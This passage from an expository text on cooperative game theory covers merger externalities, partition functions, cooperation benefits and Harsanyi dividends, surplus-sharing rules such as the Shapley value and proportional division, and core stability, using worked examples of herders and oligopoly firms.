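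Chander objects that b and c need not accept this. An equal split of the 24 among all three would give b and c 16 between them, but without a they get only 14. They do better to dissolve their partnership and restart the negotiations. Player a can foresee this and has no reason to stay out. Chander models the negotiations as a game that the players can repeat without limit, and proves that the grand coalition forms if the core, defined with outsiders acting singly, is non-empty and the payments follow a division in that core. The proof assumes that the players lose nothing by waiting, which Chander acknowledges is not true of real negotiations over climate change or world trade.

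In the three-firm market the conclusion holds even without repetition. After firm 1 leaves, firms 2 and 3 get 8 each if they stay merged and 9 each if they separate. Both therefore prefer to separate, so 9 is the more plausible value for a firm that leaves. Chander also proves that the core is non-empty under this rule for a wide class of markets in which firms' costs differ and rise ever faster with output, and concludes that the firms in such a market will act as a monopoly unless the law prevents it.

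### Mergers that lower the joint payoff

The merged pair earns 16, less than the 18 its members earned separately, because firm 3 raises its output. If firm 3 kept producing 3, the pair would cut its output from 6 to 4.5, the price would rise to 4.50, and the pair would earn 20.25. But firm 3 expects the cut and produces more. The pair and firm 3 each end up producing 4, and firm 3's profit rises from 9 to 16 although it took no part in the merger. The pair would do better if it could commit to producing 6, but after the merger this is no longer its best reply.

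A cooperation benefit can reverse the result. Suppose two merged firms save a fixed amount F, for instance because they need only one head office. A fixed saving does not change the most profitable output, so the outputs are still 4 and 4 and the pair earns 16 + F. The merger increases the pair's profit if F is more than 2.

The saving also changes what a firm can expect from leaving the grand coalition. Suppose two merged firms save 3 and three merged firms save 6, so that v(N) = 42 and an equal share is 14. If one firm leaves, the other two earn 19 merged and 18 apart, so they have a reason to stay together, and the firm that left earns 16. If all three firms expect 16 from leaving, they need 48 in total to stay, but v(N) is only 42, so the core is empty. By Chander's argument the two partners would still separate, because earning 9 each for a while and 14 each later is better than earning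 9.50 each permanently. This works only if they are patient and expect the third firm to come back.

Countries that negotiate over pollution face a similar problem. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, study four countries, three of which suffer from pollution. If a country emits e_i and total emissions are E, its payoff is

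r_i e_i − ½ e_i² − ½ β E²

if it is vulnerable, and the same without the last term if it is not. The number r_i measures how much the country gains from its own emissions. It is 6, 5 and 4 for the vulnerable countries 1, 2 and 3, and 3 for country 4. The number β measures the damage. The authors value coalitions on the assumption that outsiders act singly.

With β = 0.05, cooperation between countries 1 and 2 raises their joint payoff from 17.64 to 18.06. With β = 0.44, it lowers it. The payoffs follow from the model's equilibrium formulas:

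| β = 0.44 | All separate | Countries 1 and 2 cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Countries 1 and 2 together | −7.64 | −7.92 |
| Country 3 | −11.07 | −2.02 |
| Country 4 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Total emissions | 7.76 | 5.63 |

Countries 1 and 2 each cut their emissions by about 1.5 units. Country 3 responds by raising its own from 0.59 to 1.53, and gains 9 from the cleaner environment. Countries 1 and 2 make all the cuts and together lose 0.28. With three vulnerable countries, two of them gain by cooperating only if β is below about 0.41.

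Large agreements are hard to sustain even at β = 0.05. All four countries together would get 27.81, compared with 23.71 if they acted separately. But a vulnerable country does better staying outside an existing pair than joining it. Country 3, for example, gets 2.56 if countries 1 and 2 cooperate without it and 2.41 if it joins them. When leaving is free, the process of joining and leaving always ends with two vulnerable countries in the agreement. If leaving costs at least 1.424, nobody leaves. The grand coalition is then stable once formed, but it forms only if country 4 joins first, which happens with probability 0.19.

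### Partition functions

Robert Thrall and William Lucas avoided the choice between 9 and 16 in 1963 by keeping both numbers. A partition π divides all the players into separate groups, and a partition function gives a value V(S,π) to each coalition S in each partition that contains it. For the three firms,

V({1}, {1},{2},{3}) = 9,

V({1}, {1},{2,3}) = 16,

V({1,2}, {1,2},{3}) = 16,

V({1,2,3}, {1,2,3}) = 36,

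and the other values follow by symmetry. The market has positive externalities, since a merger among outsiders raises the value of the firm that stays out. If such mergers lowered it, the externalities would be negative. The description quickly becomes long. In a game with ten players, the other nine can group themselves in 21,147 ways, and a single player may have a different value for each of them.

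To derive a partition function from a strategic game, Chan treats each group in a partition as one player who chooses its members' strategies and collects their total payoff, then finds the equilibrium between the groups. The result is well defined only if the equilibrium is unique or all equilibria give the same payoffs. Conversely, Chan proves that every partition function in which merging strictly raises a group's total can be derived from some strategic game. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the three-firm market does not satisfy it but its partition function still comes from a strategic game.

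A coalition that considers leaving still has to form a view of which partition will result. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, it assigns probabilities h(π) to the partitions that contain it, and its value is the expected payoff:

V^h(S) = Σ h(π) · V(S,π), summing over all partitions π that contain S.

The assumption that outsiders act singly is the special case in which the partition with separate outsiders has probability 1. The assumption that they merge is the opposite extreme. If a firm in the three-firm market thinks the other two will stay merged with probability p, it expects

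9(1 − p) + 16p = 9 + 7p.

The core is non-empty if this is at most 12, so p can be at most 3/7, or about 43 percent.

For games with more players, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos assume that players of equal standing have equal values, and prove that the core is non-empty if coalitions consider large outside groups less and less likely as the number of players grows. Adding a fourth firm to the market shows why this is necessary. The total is still 36, so an equal share falls to 9. A lone firm earns 5.76 if the three others separate and 16 if they all merge. If it considers only these two possibilities, it will accept 9 only if it puts the probability of a full merger at no more than 32 percent. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos justify the condition by arguing that larger numbers of outsiders find it harder to coordinate. They do not require the beliefs to be correct, and suggest treating them as a rule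 of thumb for players who cannot work out what the others will do.

Casajus and colleagues study a solution that fixes the probabilities in advance. If the outsiders number m and form groups with b_1, b_2, … members, the partition gets the weight

(b_1 − 1)! · (b_2 − 1)! · … / m!

Two outsiders are separate with probability ½ and merged with probability ½, so a single firm in the market is worth 12.50 on average. The solution then applies the Shapley value to these averages and gives each firm 12. A firm would expect 12.50 by leaving, so the core is empty, and the division is fair by the solution's axioms but not stable. Casajus and colleagues show that this solution is the only efficient one with balanced contributions, meaning that removing one player changes a second player's payoff by as much as removing the second changes the first's. The result depends on a particular rule for removing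 a player from a game with externalities.

### Leaving and grouping at a fixed profile

We can calculate a coalition's value at a profile without assuming what outsiders will do, because the profile specifies their strategies. If firms 1 and 2 produce 2 units each and firm 3 produces 4, the price is 4 and firm 3 earns 16. But v({3},x) is the same whether firms 1 and 2 have merged or independently produce 2 each. This doesn't matter when δ is zero, since the price depends only on the outputs, but it can matter when a group's cooperation benefit depends on how others cooperate. Suppose there are four firms, and firms 1 and 2 save 3 by sharing a warehouse, but only 1 if firms 3 and 4 also share one and drive up the rent. The outputs can be the same in both cases, but δ({1,2},x) can have only one value. The modeller has to make the value depend on the partition as well, or include the decision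 to share a warehouse in each firm's strategy.

The value at a profile also does not measure what a coalition could obtain by leaving. Suppose firms 1 and 2 produce 1 unit each and firm 3 produces 4. The price is 6 and the firms earn 6, 6 and 24. With no cooperation benefit, this is the only division in the core of the cooperative game at that profile. Yet firm 1 could leave the agreement and earn 9, even if everyone then acted separately. The core does not rule this division out because it compares a firm's share only with what the firm earns at that profile, where everyone still produces what the agreement prescribes.

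One could instead let a coalition change its own strategies while the outsiders' strategies stay fixed. When each firm produces 2 units and earns 12, a firm that switches to 4 units earns 16. But if the other two have not merged, each of them will want to change its output too, and all three end up producing 3 units and earning 9. Moreover, at every profile in this market, some coalition can gain by changing its strategies while the others' stay fixed. The only profile at which no single firm can gain is 3 units each, and there any two firms could raise their joint profit from 18 to 20.25. Chander makes the same point about oligopolies in general, which have no strong Nash equilibrium, meaning a profile at which no coalition can gain in this way.

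Xiang and colleagues say the value at a profile overcomes the defects of the older methods. This holds as long as a contract binds everyone to an allocation rule, because then no coalition can leave and nobody needs to know what it would get by leaving. If the three firms are free to leave, the modeller still has to decide whether a departing firm would earn 9 or 16. The choice matters because an equal share of 12 is more than 9 but less than 16.

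## Specifying the cooperation benefit

The strategic game determines the payoff sum u(S,x), but the modeller has to supply δ(S,x) for every group of two or more players at every profile. That is 2ⁿ − n − 1 numbers per profile, which comes to one for two players, four for three and 1,013 for ten. Before choosing them, the modeller has to know which gains the payoffs already include.

### Gains that the payoffs already contain

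People use the phrase "1 + 1 > 2" both for choosing better strategies together and for producing something extra. The 10 the herders gain by moving from overgrazing to restraint is a coordination gain, which the payoff table already includes, so it adds nothing to δ. The 6 they save by sharing a shepherd is synergy and belongs in δ.

To separate the two in general, compare a group's value at two profiles. If the players move from x to y, the value of S changes by

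v(S,y) − v(S,x) = [u(S,y) − u(S,x)] + [δ(S,y) − δ(S,x)].

The first bracket is the coordination gain and the second is the change in the cooperation benefit. If the herders go from overgrazing with separate shepherds to restrained grazing with a shared shepherd, their value rises by 26 − 10 = 16, of which 10 is the coordination gain and 6 is the change in the cooperation benefit.

Suppose a modeller reasons that cooperation is worth 10 to the herders and sets δ = 10 at joint restraint. The pair's value becomes 30, but the pasture yields only 20. An equal split would then assign each herder 15, when only 10 each is available.

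The same mistake is easy to make with real accounts. If the herders already share a shepherd, last year's books show a profit of 13 each. A modeller who uses these figures as payoffs and then adds δ = 6 values the pair at 32 instead of 26. Entering 13 each with δ = 0 gives the right total, but it implies that a herder could earn 13 alone, which leaves no gain from cooperation to bargain over. Payoffs of 10 each with δ = 6 give the right total and the right solo values.

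The change in profit from a merger can understate or overstate synergy. In the three-firm market, a merger that saves two firms 3 on a head office raises their joint profit by only 1, because without the saving that profit would fall by 2. A merger of all three raises total profit by 9 even without synergy.

### Conditions on the added term

A single player has nobody to cooperate with, so δ({i},x) should be zero for every player i. Xiang and colleagues describe δ as a benefit of cooperation, which implies this, but they formally require only that δ ≥ 0. They also mention the case in which δ(·,x) equals a constant c, which makes sense only for groups of two or more. Taken literally, it gives c even to a player who cooperates with nobody. With c = 6, each restrained herder would be worth 16 alone and the pair would be worth 26, so the two would do better apart and the core would be empty.

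One might also expect δ to grow with membership:

δ(S,x) ≤ δ(T,x) whenever T contains S.

This is reasonable if newcomers can stand aside while the others carry on as before. It fails if they get in the way, for example when a warehouse built for two firms has to hold the stock of three.

Growth with membership does not guarantee that groups gain by merging. Suppose there are four firms, and every group of two or more saves 6 by sharing a warehouse. Two separate pairs save 12 between them, but all four together save only 6. Superadditivity excludes this case:

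δ(S ∪ T, x) ≥ δ(S,x) + δ(T,x) for all S and T with no member in common.

Since the payoff sum of a merged group is the sum of its parts' payoff sums, the payoffs cancel out:

v(S ∪ T, x) − v(S,x) − v(T,x) = δ(S ∪ T, x) − δ(S,x) − δ(T,x).

The cooperative game at x is therefore superadditive exactly when δ is and, by the same cancellation, convex exactly when δ is. If δ is nonnegative and superadditive, it also never decreases when a coalition gains members, because δ(S ∪ T, x) ≥ δ(S, x) + δ(T, x) ≥ δ(S, x) for disjoint S and T.

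Whether δ should be superadditive depends on what a merged group is free to do. If the four firms can merge and still run two warehouses, they can save 12. The modeller can build this freedom in by replacing δ with

δ*(S,x) = max over π of [ Σ δ(T,x) ],

where π is any way of dividing S into separate groups T. The replacement is superadditive for every δ. But if merging commits the firms to a single warehouse, the original 6 is correct and the game is not superadditive.

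### Benefits for belonging and benefits for behaviour

The modeller also has to decide whether δ varies with the profile. Suppose sharing a shepherd saves the herders 6 in total, however many sheep they keep, and they split the saving equally. Every payoff in the table rises by 3, so overgrazing is still each herder's best choice. If the shepherd can manage only the smaller flocks, the herders make this saving only when both restrain. If one herder restrains, the other then gets 13 by restraining too and 12 by overgrazing, so joint restraint is an equilibrium.

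In *Formation of coalition structures as a non-cooperative game 1*, Levando (2016) studies a benefit that depends only on membership. Two players each choose High or Low. Both get 0 if both choose Low and −2 if both choose High. If their choices differ, the one who chose High gets 3 and the other gets −5. Each player also chooses whether to join the other in a coalition, which forms only if both want it. Belonging to the coalition does not affect the payoffs. High is always the better choice for each player, so both choosing High is an equilibrium whether or not they form the coalition. Levando concludes that cooperation in payoffs and cooperation in membership are different things.

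Levando then gives each player a bonus ε > 0 if the coalition forms. In the notation used here, δ({1,2},x) = 2ε at every profile where both have chosen to join. The players now have a reason to join, but they still choose High and earn −2 + ε each, because the bonus is the same for High and Low. Staying apart is also an equilibrium, since joining alone changes nothing, although Levando regards the equilibrium where both join as unique. The equilibrium where they stay apart is fragile, because joining is never worse than staying out and is better whenever the other player joins.

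Making membership part of the strategy also helps when a group's benefit depends on how outsiders are grouped. In another of Levando's examples, four executives choose tables at a company dinner. The president and the senior vice-president get 10 each from sharing a table if the other two vice-presidents each eat alone, but only 8 each if those two sit together, where they might exchange rumours. The pair is therefore worth either 20 or 16, but it has a single value at each strategy profile if the profile records where everyone sits.

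### What each group adds

A group's benefit may come mostly from smaller groups inside it. To find what is new, one can subtract everything that the smaller groups already create. The result is the group's Harsanyi dividend, which John Harsanyi introduced in 1959:

d(S,x) = v(S,x) − Σ d(T,x), summing over all smaller non-empty groups T inside S.

Working upwards from single players gives an equivalent formula without dividends on the right-hand side:

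d(S,x) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T,x), summing over all groups T inside S, including S itself.

Abe (2026), in *How outside options are incorporated into payoff distributions*, interprets a group's dividend as the net surplus not attributable to any smaller group. A group can therefore have a high value and a dividend of zero. In an example from *Weighted Proportional Toll Sharing on General Highway Networks* (2026), the players are segments of a toll road. Three segments together bring in 90, but one pair has a dividend of 60 and another pair has 30, so the dividend of the trio is zero.

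For v = u + δ, a single player's dividend is f_i(x). The dividend of any larger group depends only on δ, because the payoff sum u cancels out. For two players, u({1,2},x) − f_1(x) − f_2(x) = 0, and u also cancels for three or more players.

Suppose three herders restrain their flocks and each pays a shepherd 6. Any two can share one shepherd and save 6. All three can share one if they also hire a helper for 4, so they pay 10 instead of 18 and save 8.

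| Group | δ | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| Any two herders | 6 | 6 |
| All three herders | 8 | 8 − 6 − 6 − 6 = −10 |

The three pairs' dividends add up to 18, which the herders could save only by dismissing three shepherds. They can dismiss at most two, which lowers the trio's dividend by 6, and the helper's wage lowers it by another 4, to −10. *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations* (2026) calls a pair's positive dividend synergy, a negative one redundancy and a zero one independence. The trio's dividend is redundancy in this sense, since the three pairs' savings overlap.

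Adding the third herder still raises the saving from 6 to 8, so the negative dividend is not a reason to keep that herder out. But the third herder adds only 2, compared with 6 for the second, and the condition δ ≥ 0 would allow the third to add even less. If all three together saved nothing, δ would still be nonnegative, even though adding the third herder would eliminate a saving of 6. The table shows how much the trio must save to meet each of the stronger conditions when every pair saves 6.

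| Saving of all three | Condition on δ |
|---|---|
| At least 0 | Nonnegative |
| At least 6 | Grows with membership and is superadditive |
| At least 12 | Convex |
| At least 18 | No negative dividends |

*Positivity and convexity in incomplete cooperative games* (2020) calls games that meet the last condition "positive". The herders' saving of 8 is enough to make the game superadditive but not enough to make it convex.

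Dividends can also make δ easier to specify. If firms benefit only from links between pairs, such as two firms sharing a delivery route, a modeller can estimate one number per pair and add them up. For ten firms, that means 45 numbers instead of 1,013. But for the shepherds, adding up the pairs gives a saving of 18 instead of 8, because it ignores the overlap.

### Savings that change the best strategies

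A fixed saving, such as one on head office costs, does not change the best output, so one can work out the strategies first and add the saving afterwards. This does not work for a saving on each unit produced, which makes a larger output more profitable.

Suppose each firm in the three-firm market now has a cost of 4 per unit. Acting separately, each produces 2 units, the price is 6 and each earns 4. Firms 1 and 2 then merge and cut their cost to 2 per unit by sharing a production line. If the modeller ignores the saving, the pair and firm 3 each produce 2.67 units, the price is 6.67 and the pair earns 7.11. Adding a saving of 2 on each of the pair's 2.67 units raises its profit to 12.44. But with a cost of 2 per unit, the pair would produce more than 2.67 units.

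| | Saving added afterwards | Saving included from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Pair's output | 2.67 | 4 |
| Firm 3's output | 2.67 | 2 |
| Price | 6.67 | 6 |
| Pair's profit | 12.44 | 16 |
| Firm 3's profit | 7.11 | 4 |

Adding the saving afterwards understates the pair's profit and overstates both firm 3's profit and the price. The saving can still go into δ if δ varies with output. With

δ({1,2},x) = 2(q_1 + q_2),

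the pair's value at every profile equals the profit of a firm with a cost of 2 per unit, and a pair that maximises v instead of u produces 4 units. If the partners choose their outputs separately, their choices also depend on how they share the saving.

Some forms of cooperation give players options that the original game lacks. For example, two firms may be able to build a plant that neither could run alone. No strategy profile x in the original game includes that plant, so the modeller has to add it to the strategy sets to represent its benefit.

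In the example, the pair's unit cost has to fall by half to keep the price at 6. *Merger Analysis with Unobserved Prices* (2024) calculates the same kind of break-even cost reduction for the stores of two merging firms, after they sell some stores to preserve competition. A 5.2 percent cost reduction would prevent a price rise at 90 percent of the remaining stores, and a 9.9 percent reduction would prevent one at 99 percent. Without any reduction, the merger would cost consumers about 383 million dollars a year.

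### Costs of working together

Cooperation takes meetings, shared procedures and time, and these costs can exceed the benefit. Evdokimov (2026), in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining*, models a joint venture with such costs. With C as the set of participating firms, the venture is worth

Σ w_i − Σ g_A(|C ∩ A|).

The first sum adds up the contributions w_i of the firms in C. The second sum runs over groups A, such as the firms that use one facility, the firms in one region, and all firms. The cost g_A depends on how many members of A take part, and each additional participant adds at least as much to the cost as the previous one did.

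Suppose three firms contribute 10, 10 and 3, and the coordination cost is 0 for one firm, 1 for two and 5 for three. The first two firms are worth 19 together, but all three are worth only 18, because the third firm contributes 3 and raises the cost by 4.

If we treat the contributions as payoffs f_i(x), the coordination costs give δ = −1 for two firms and δ = −5 for three, which the condition δ ≥ 0 excludes. The condition is justified if players can stop cooperating when cooperating makes them worse off. For example, two herders who lose more through arguments over a shared shepherd than they save can go back to having a shepherd each, and δ is then zero.

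But sometimes players cannot avoid the cost. An agreement may oblige its members to hold meetings or harmonise their accounts even when the cost exceeds the benefit. Xiang and colleagues always divide the value of the grand coalition, so a player cannot opt out once the profile is fixed. When the cost is unavoidable, the modeller should set δ to the gross benefit minus the cost, even if the result is negative. If δ(N,x) is negative, the players have less to divide than the sum of their payoffs, so at least one of them must get less than f_i(x) under any allocation rule.

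Levando's bonus can also be negative, for players who dislike being in a coalition. The coalition then never forms in equilibrium, since either player can avoid the loss by staying out. A later version, *Formation of coalition structures as a non-cooperative game* (Levando, 2021), drops the bonus and assumes that forming a coalition costs nothing.

### Measuring synergy in mergers

Measuring synergy requires comparing what partners achieve together with what they would have achieved apart, excluding any gains from raising prices. Research on company mergers comes closest to doing this.

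Demirer and Karaduman (2024), in *Do Mergers and Acquisitions Improve Efficiency?*, studied US power plants between 2000 and 2023, when generators changed owners 3,515 times in 505 deals. They measured efficiency from hourly records of the fuel each generator burned and the electricity it produced, so they could not mistake higher prices for higher efficiency. They compared acquired plants with plants that had not changed hands, before and after each deal. Efficiency rose by 2 percent on average, and by 5 percent if the plant's direct owner changed. It did not change significantly if only the parent company changed. The improvement began about five months after the deal and levelled off after eighteen.

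About three-quarters of the gain came from running individual generators better. The rest came from steadier production, which counts here as a change of strategy and not as part of δ. Demirer and Karaduman found no evidence that owners gained by shifting production between plants, which would also have been a coordination gain. More than half of the acquired plants had a new manager within a year, but spending on equipment did not rise, so the new owners seem to have brought better operating methods.

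Fuel makes up 79 percent of operating costs, so a 5 percent gain in efficiency lowers those costs by roughly 4 percent. Because the saving applies to each unit produced, it should lead a firm to produce more, and the acquired generators did produce 7.3 percent more. A one-third drop in outages probably explains part of the increase. The seller usually has no further role in the plant, so these figures are only a rough guide to what two firms gain by working together.

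Most industries lack such detailed records, so researchers rely on company accounts. After a merger, the target's accounts are combined with the buyer's. Suppose a buyer earns 120 for every 100 it spends on inputs, and a target of the same size earns 100. Together they earn 110 per 100 spent. Compared with the buyer alone, productivity seems to have fallen from 120 to 110, although neither firm has changed.

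Hess and Wang (2025), in *Measuring Merger Effects with Revenue Data*, avoid this by adding together the two firms' pre-merger accounts. This gives a baseline equivalent to u(S,x), the partners' combined result without cooperation. In 3,759 Spanish mergers between firms in the same industry from 1997 to 2022, they found that within eight years revenue relative to inputs rose by about 4 percent and markups, the margin of price over cost, by 5 to 6 percent. When they used the buyer's accounts alone as the baseline, both effects became negative.

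Revenue rises when a firm becomes more efficient, but also when it charges more, so the 4 percent is not a pure measure of synergy. Hess and Wang argue that higher prices cannot explain all of it, because revenue productivity rose in most industries with many mergers, while markups increased substantially in only a few, especially health care. Other research has given mixed results. Demirer and Karaduman cite a study of US manufacturing plants that found higher markups but no gain in productivity, and one of concrete producers that found a 6 percent gain in productivity but also higher prices.

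*The Effects of Horizontal Merger Operating Efficiencies on Rivals, Customers, and Suppliers* uses managers' forecasts of savings when they announce a merger, collected from news stories and press releases. The forecasts give a figure for each deal, but managers have an interest in making their deals look good.

Even accurate measurements come only from firms that decided to merge. Metcalfe, Sollaci and Syverson (2026), in *Proposed Mergers Where Efficiencies Are Needed Most Might Be the Least Likely*, assume that a merger brings a gain M from market power and a gain C from lower costs, and that firms propose it only if M + C reaches some threshold K. In their simplest example, M and C are unrelated across all possible mergers, each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and K is 1. Firms that gain more market power need smaller savings to make a merger worthwhile,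 so the expected cost gain among proposed mergers falls from 1.53 when M is 0 to 0.80 when M is 1 and 0.29 when M is 2.

In the same example, the average cost gain is 0 across all possible mergers but about 0.92 among the proposed ones. A modeller who estimates δ from actual mergers and applies it to every coalition in a game will therefore tend to overstate it, particularly for groups that would not have chosen to cooperate.

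## Dividing the value at a given profile

Once the players have chosen their strategies, and the payoffs and the cooperation benefit at the resulting profile x are known, they still have to divide v(N,x). In the earlier example, three herders each pay a shepherd 6, and they save 6 if two of them share a shepherd and 8 if all three do. Suppose their flocks differ in size, so that they earn 10, 4 and 1 after each pays for a shepherd.

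| Group | Payoff sum | δ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herder 1 alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Herder 2 alone | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Herder 3 alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Herders 1 and 2 | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Herders 1 and 3 | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| Herders 2 and 3 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| All three | 15 | 8 | 23 |

### Separating payoffs from the benefit

When player i joins a group S, the group's value rises by

v(S ∪ {i}, x) − v(S,x) = f_i(x) + [δ(S ∪ {i}, x) − δ(S,x)].

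The payoff f_i(x) appears in every order of arrival, so it also appears in the average:

φ_i(v) at x = f_i(x) + φ_i(δ) at x.

Xiang and colleagues use this step when they compare allocation rules. Under the Shapley value, players keep their own payoffs and share only the benefit. In the table, a herder adds nothing to the savings by arriving first, 6 by arriving second and 2 by arriving last. The average is 8/3, or 2.67, and adding it to each herder's own payoff gives payments of 12.67, 6.67 and 3.67.

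A player's share of the benefit can be negative. Suppose herder 3 quarrels with everyone, so any group that includes herder 3 saves nothing, while herders 1 and 2 can still save 6 as a pair. The benefit is nonnegative for every group, as the model requires, but herder 3 eliminates the saving of 6 when arriving last. The payments are then 11, 5 and −1, and herder 3 would do better alone. If δ is superadditive, no share can be negative, because no arrival lowers the benefit.

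The core separates in the same way. Let b_i = a_i − f_i(x) be what player i receives beyond their own payoff. Subtracting the payoffs from both sides of each core condition gives

Σ b_i = δ(N,x) over all players, and Σ b_i ≥ δ(S,x) over the members of every coalition S.

These are the conditions for the core of δ at x, so the core of v at x is the core of δ at x shifted by f(x). Bando, Hirai and colleagues (2026) use the same subtraction to simplify their proofs in *Cores of 3-distant convex games*.

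Whether a stable division exists therefore depends only on δ. If herder 1 earned 100 instead of 10, this would not change. Since a single player has no cooperation benefit, every core division gives each player i at least f_i(x).

### Equal or proportional shares

The Shapley value splits the herders' savings equally because the three herders contribute equally to them. Suppose herder 3's sheep need their own shepherd, so that only herders 1 and 2 can share one, and both the pair and the trio save 6. The Shapley value then gives 3 each to herders 1 and 2 and nothing to herder 3, so their payments are 13, 7 and 1. Sharing the 6 equally among all three gives payments of 12, 6 and 3. Herders 1 and 2 would then get 18 together, although they could make 20 without herder 3.

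Equal sharing of the benefit has a practical advantage, however. It requires only the payoffs and the total, whereas the Shapley value requires δ for every group. Zou, van den Brink and Funaki (2020), in *Sharing the Surplus and Proportional Values*, compare four rules that use only this information. The rules differ in how they treat the players' solo values and how they treat the surplus. Applied to the 23, they give:

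| | Equal shares of the benefit | Benefit in proportion to payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| **Each herder keeps their own payoff** | Equal surplus division: 12.67, 6.67, 3.67 | Proportional division: 15.33, 6.13, 1.53 |
| **The herders pool their payoffs and share them equally** | Equal division: 7.67 each | Egalitarian proportional surplus division: 10.33, 7.13, 5.53 |

Equal division leaves herder 1 with 7.67, less than the 10 they have alone. The benefit would have to be at least 15 to prevent this. The rule in the bottom right corner leaves herder 1 slightly better off, but would leave them worse off if the benefit were below 7.50. Both rules in the top row leave everyone with at least their own payoff, as long as the payoffs are positive.

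The herders have to choose between the rules in the top row. *Equal versus proportional sharing* (Moulin, 2013) introduces surplus sharing as a problem with no obvious answer. The case for equal shares here is that the herders contribute equally to the savings, since each paid 6 for a shepherd and together they now pay 10. Under equal shares each pays 3.33. Under proportional division herder 1 pays 0.67, herder 2 pays 3.87 and herder 3 pays 5.47, so the herder with the highest income pays least.

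Proportional division is more convincing if payoffs reflect what people put in, as they might for partners who invested different amounts. It gives everyone the same return, here 8/15, or 53 percent on top of their payoff. It also gives no one a reason to split into several players. If herder 1 registers half the flock in a relative's name, the payoffs become 5, 5, 4 and 1. With equal shares of the 8, the two halves together get 14 instead of 12.67. Under proportional division they still get 15.33.

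But proportional division breaks down when some payoffs are negative. In the earlier example, the upstream firm has invested 4 dollars and is worth −4 alone, the downstream firm is worth 0 alone, and the two are worth 3 together. The formula gives the upstream firm a share of −4/(−4 + 0) = 1, so it receives all 3. Zou and colleagues limit their analysis to games in which the solo values are all positive or all negative.

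### The axioms behind the rules

Equal and proportional sharing of a surplus have much in common. Both meet the following four conditions:

- No group can raise its total by moving payoffs among its members beforehand.
- Each player's payment rises linearly with the benefit.
- Dividing the benefit in instalments, and adding each instalment to the payoffs before dividing the next, gives the same result as dividing it all at once.
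- The division within a group depends only on the group's total and its members' own payoffs.

When players differ only in what they earn alone, any three of these conditions exclude every rule except equal and proportional sharing.

Choosing between the two means deciding what a player's payment may depend on. Funaki, Koriyama and Nakada (2025), in *A Characterization of Egalitarian and Proportional Sharing Principles*, state a theorem by Funaki and Koriyama about rules that divide the whole total and treat identical players equally. If a player's payment under such a rule depends only on their own payoff and the size of the benefit, the rule is equal surplus division. If it depends only on their own payoff and the ratio of the total value to the payoff sum, the rule is proportional division.

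Herder 1's payment shows why. Herder 1 has a payoff of 10, and the benefit is 8. Three identical herders with payoffs of 10 and the same benefit would have a total of 38, so equal treatment would give each 12.67. If a herder's payment depends only on the herder's own payoff and the benefit, herder 1 must also get 12.67 in the original game. The proportional version uses the ratio, 23/15, instead of the benefit. Three identical herders with payoffs of 10 and the same ratio would have a total of 46, so each would get 15.33, and so must herder 1.

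The two rules therefore differ in whether a player's payment depends on the other players' incomes. If the incomes of herders 2 and 3 rose to 10 each and the benefit stayed at 8, herder 1 would still get 12.67 under equal surplus division, but herder 1's payment under proportional division would fall from 15.33 to 12.67. Funaki and colleagues extend the analysis to players who have not settled on a benchmark, which could be something other than their solo values.

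Another group of axioms distinguishes these rules by how they treat unproductive or harmful players. The Shapley value, equal division and equal surplus division all divide the whole value, treat identical players equally and are additive. In *Null or Nullifying Players* (van den Brink, 2007), a single further condition separates the Shapley value from equal division:

| Rule | Which player gets no reward |
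|---|---|
| Shapley value | One who adds nothing to any group gets nothing |
| Equal division | One whose presence reduces every group's value to zero gets nothing |
| Equal surplus division | One whose presence cancels every group's cooperation benefit gets only their own payoff |

Under equal surplus division, a herder who needs a separate shepherd still gets a third of the others' savings, and the quarrelsome herder, who cancels all savings, gets a payoff of 1. The Shapley value gives the first herder no share of the savings and makes the quarrelsome one pay 2.

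### Why the three herders have no stable division

No division of the 23 is stable, so none of the rules can give one. A core division must give each pair of herders at least 6 of the benefit. Each herder is in two of the three pairs, so the total benefit would have to be at least 18/2 = 9, but the herders save only 8.

Suppose the herders start with 2.67 each. Herders 1 and 2 can leave, share a shepherd and take 3 each, which leaves herder 3 with no savings. Herder 3 can then offer herder 1 a new partnership in which herder 1 gets 4 and herder 3 gets 2. Now herder 2 has nothing, and can offer herder 3 more than 2. Whatever the agreement, some pair can do better on its own. The core is therefore empty, which Serrano describes as a situation of strong instability.

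If the herders end up as a pair and a single herder, their total is 21 instead of 23. A contract that binds everyone to an allocation rule would avoid this loss. With equal shares, each pair gets 5.33 of the savings and could get 6 by leaving, so a pair would also stay if leaving cost it more than 0.67. An outside subsidy of 1 to the group of three would also be enough.

### The general condition

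For larger groups one needs a systematic way to combine the demands of overlapping coalitions. Olga Bondareva found it in 1963 and Lloyd Shapley found it independently in 1967. Assign each coalition S a weight λ_S ≥ 0 so that, for every player i,

Σ λ_S = 1, summing over the coalitions that contain i.

The core is non-empty exactly when every such set of weights satisfies

Σ λ_S v(S,x) ≤ v(N,x), summing over all coalitions.

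Manea interprets the weights as time. Each player has one unit of time to spread over the coalitions they belong to, and a coalition that is active for a fraction λ_S of the time produces that fraction of its value. The core is non-empty if no such division of time produces more than the grand coalition.

The payoffs cancel here as well. Each player's weights add up to 1, so the timetable counts each f_i(x) exactly once, and the condition becomes

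Σ λ_S δ(S,x) ≤ δ(N,x).

If each pair of herders works together half the time, the left side is ½ · (6 + 6 + 6) = 9, which is more than 8.

One half of the theorem is easy to prove. If b is a core division of the benefit, then the members of each coalition S together receive at least δ(S,x). Multiplying each of these conditions by λ_S and adding them up gives Σ λ_S δ(S,x) ≤ Σ b_i = δ(N,x). For the other half, linear programming duality shows that the smallest total that would satisfy every coalition equals the output of the most productive timetable. For the herders, both are 9.

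For three players with a superadditive benefit, only the half-time timetable needs checking. With more players, there are many more timetables to check, and for some classes of games no efficient way is known to decide whether the core is empty.

### When growing synergy is enough

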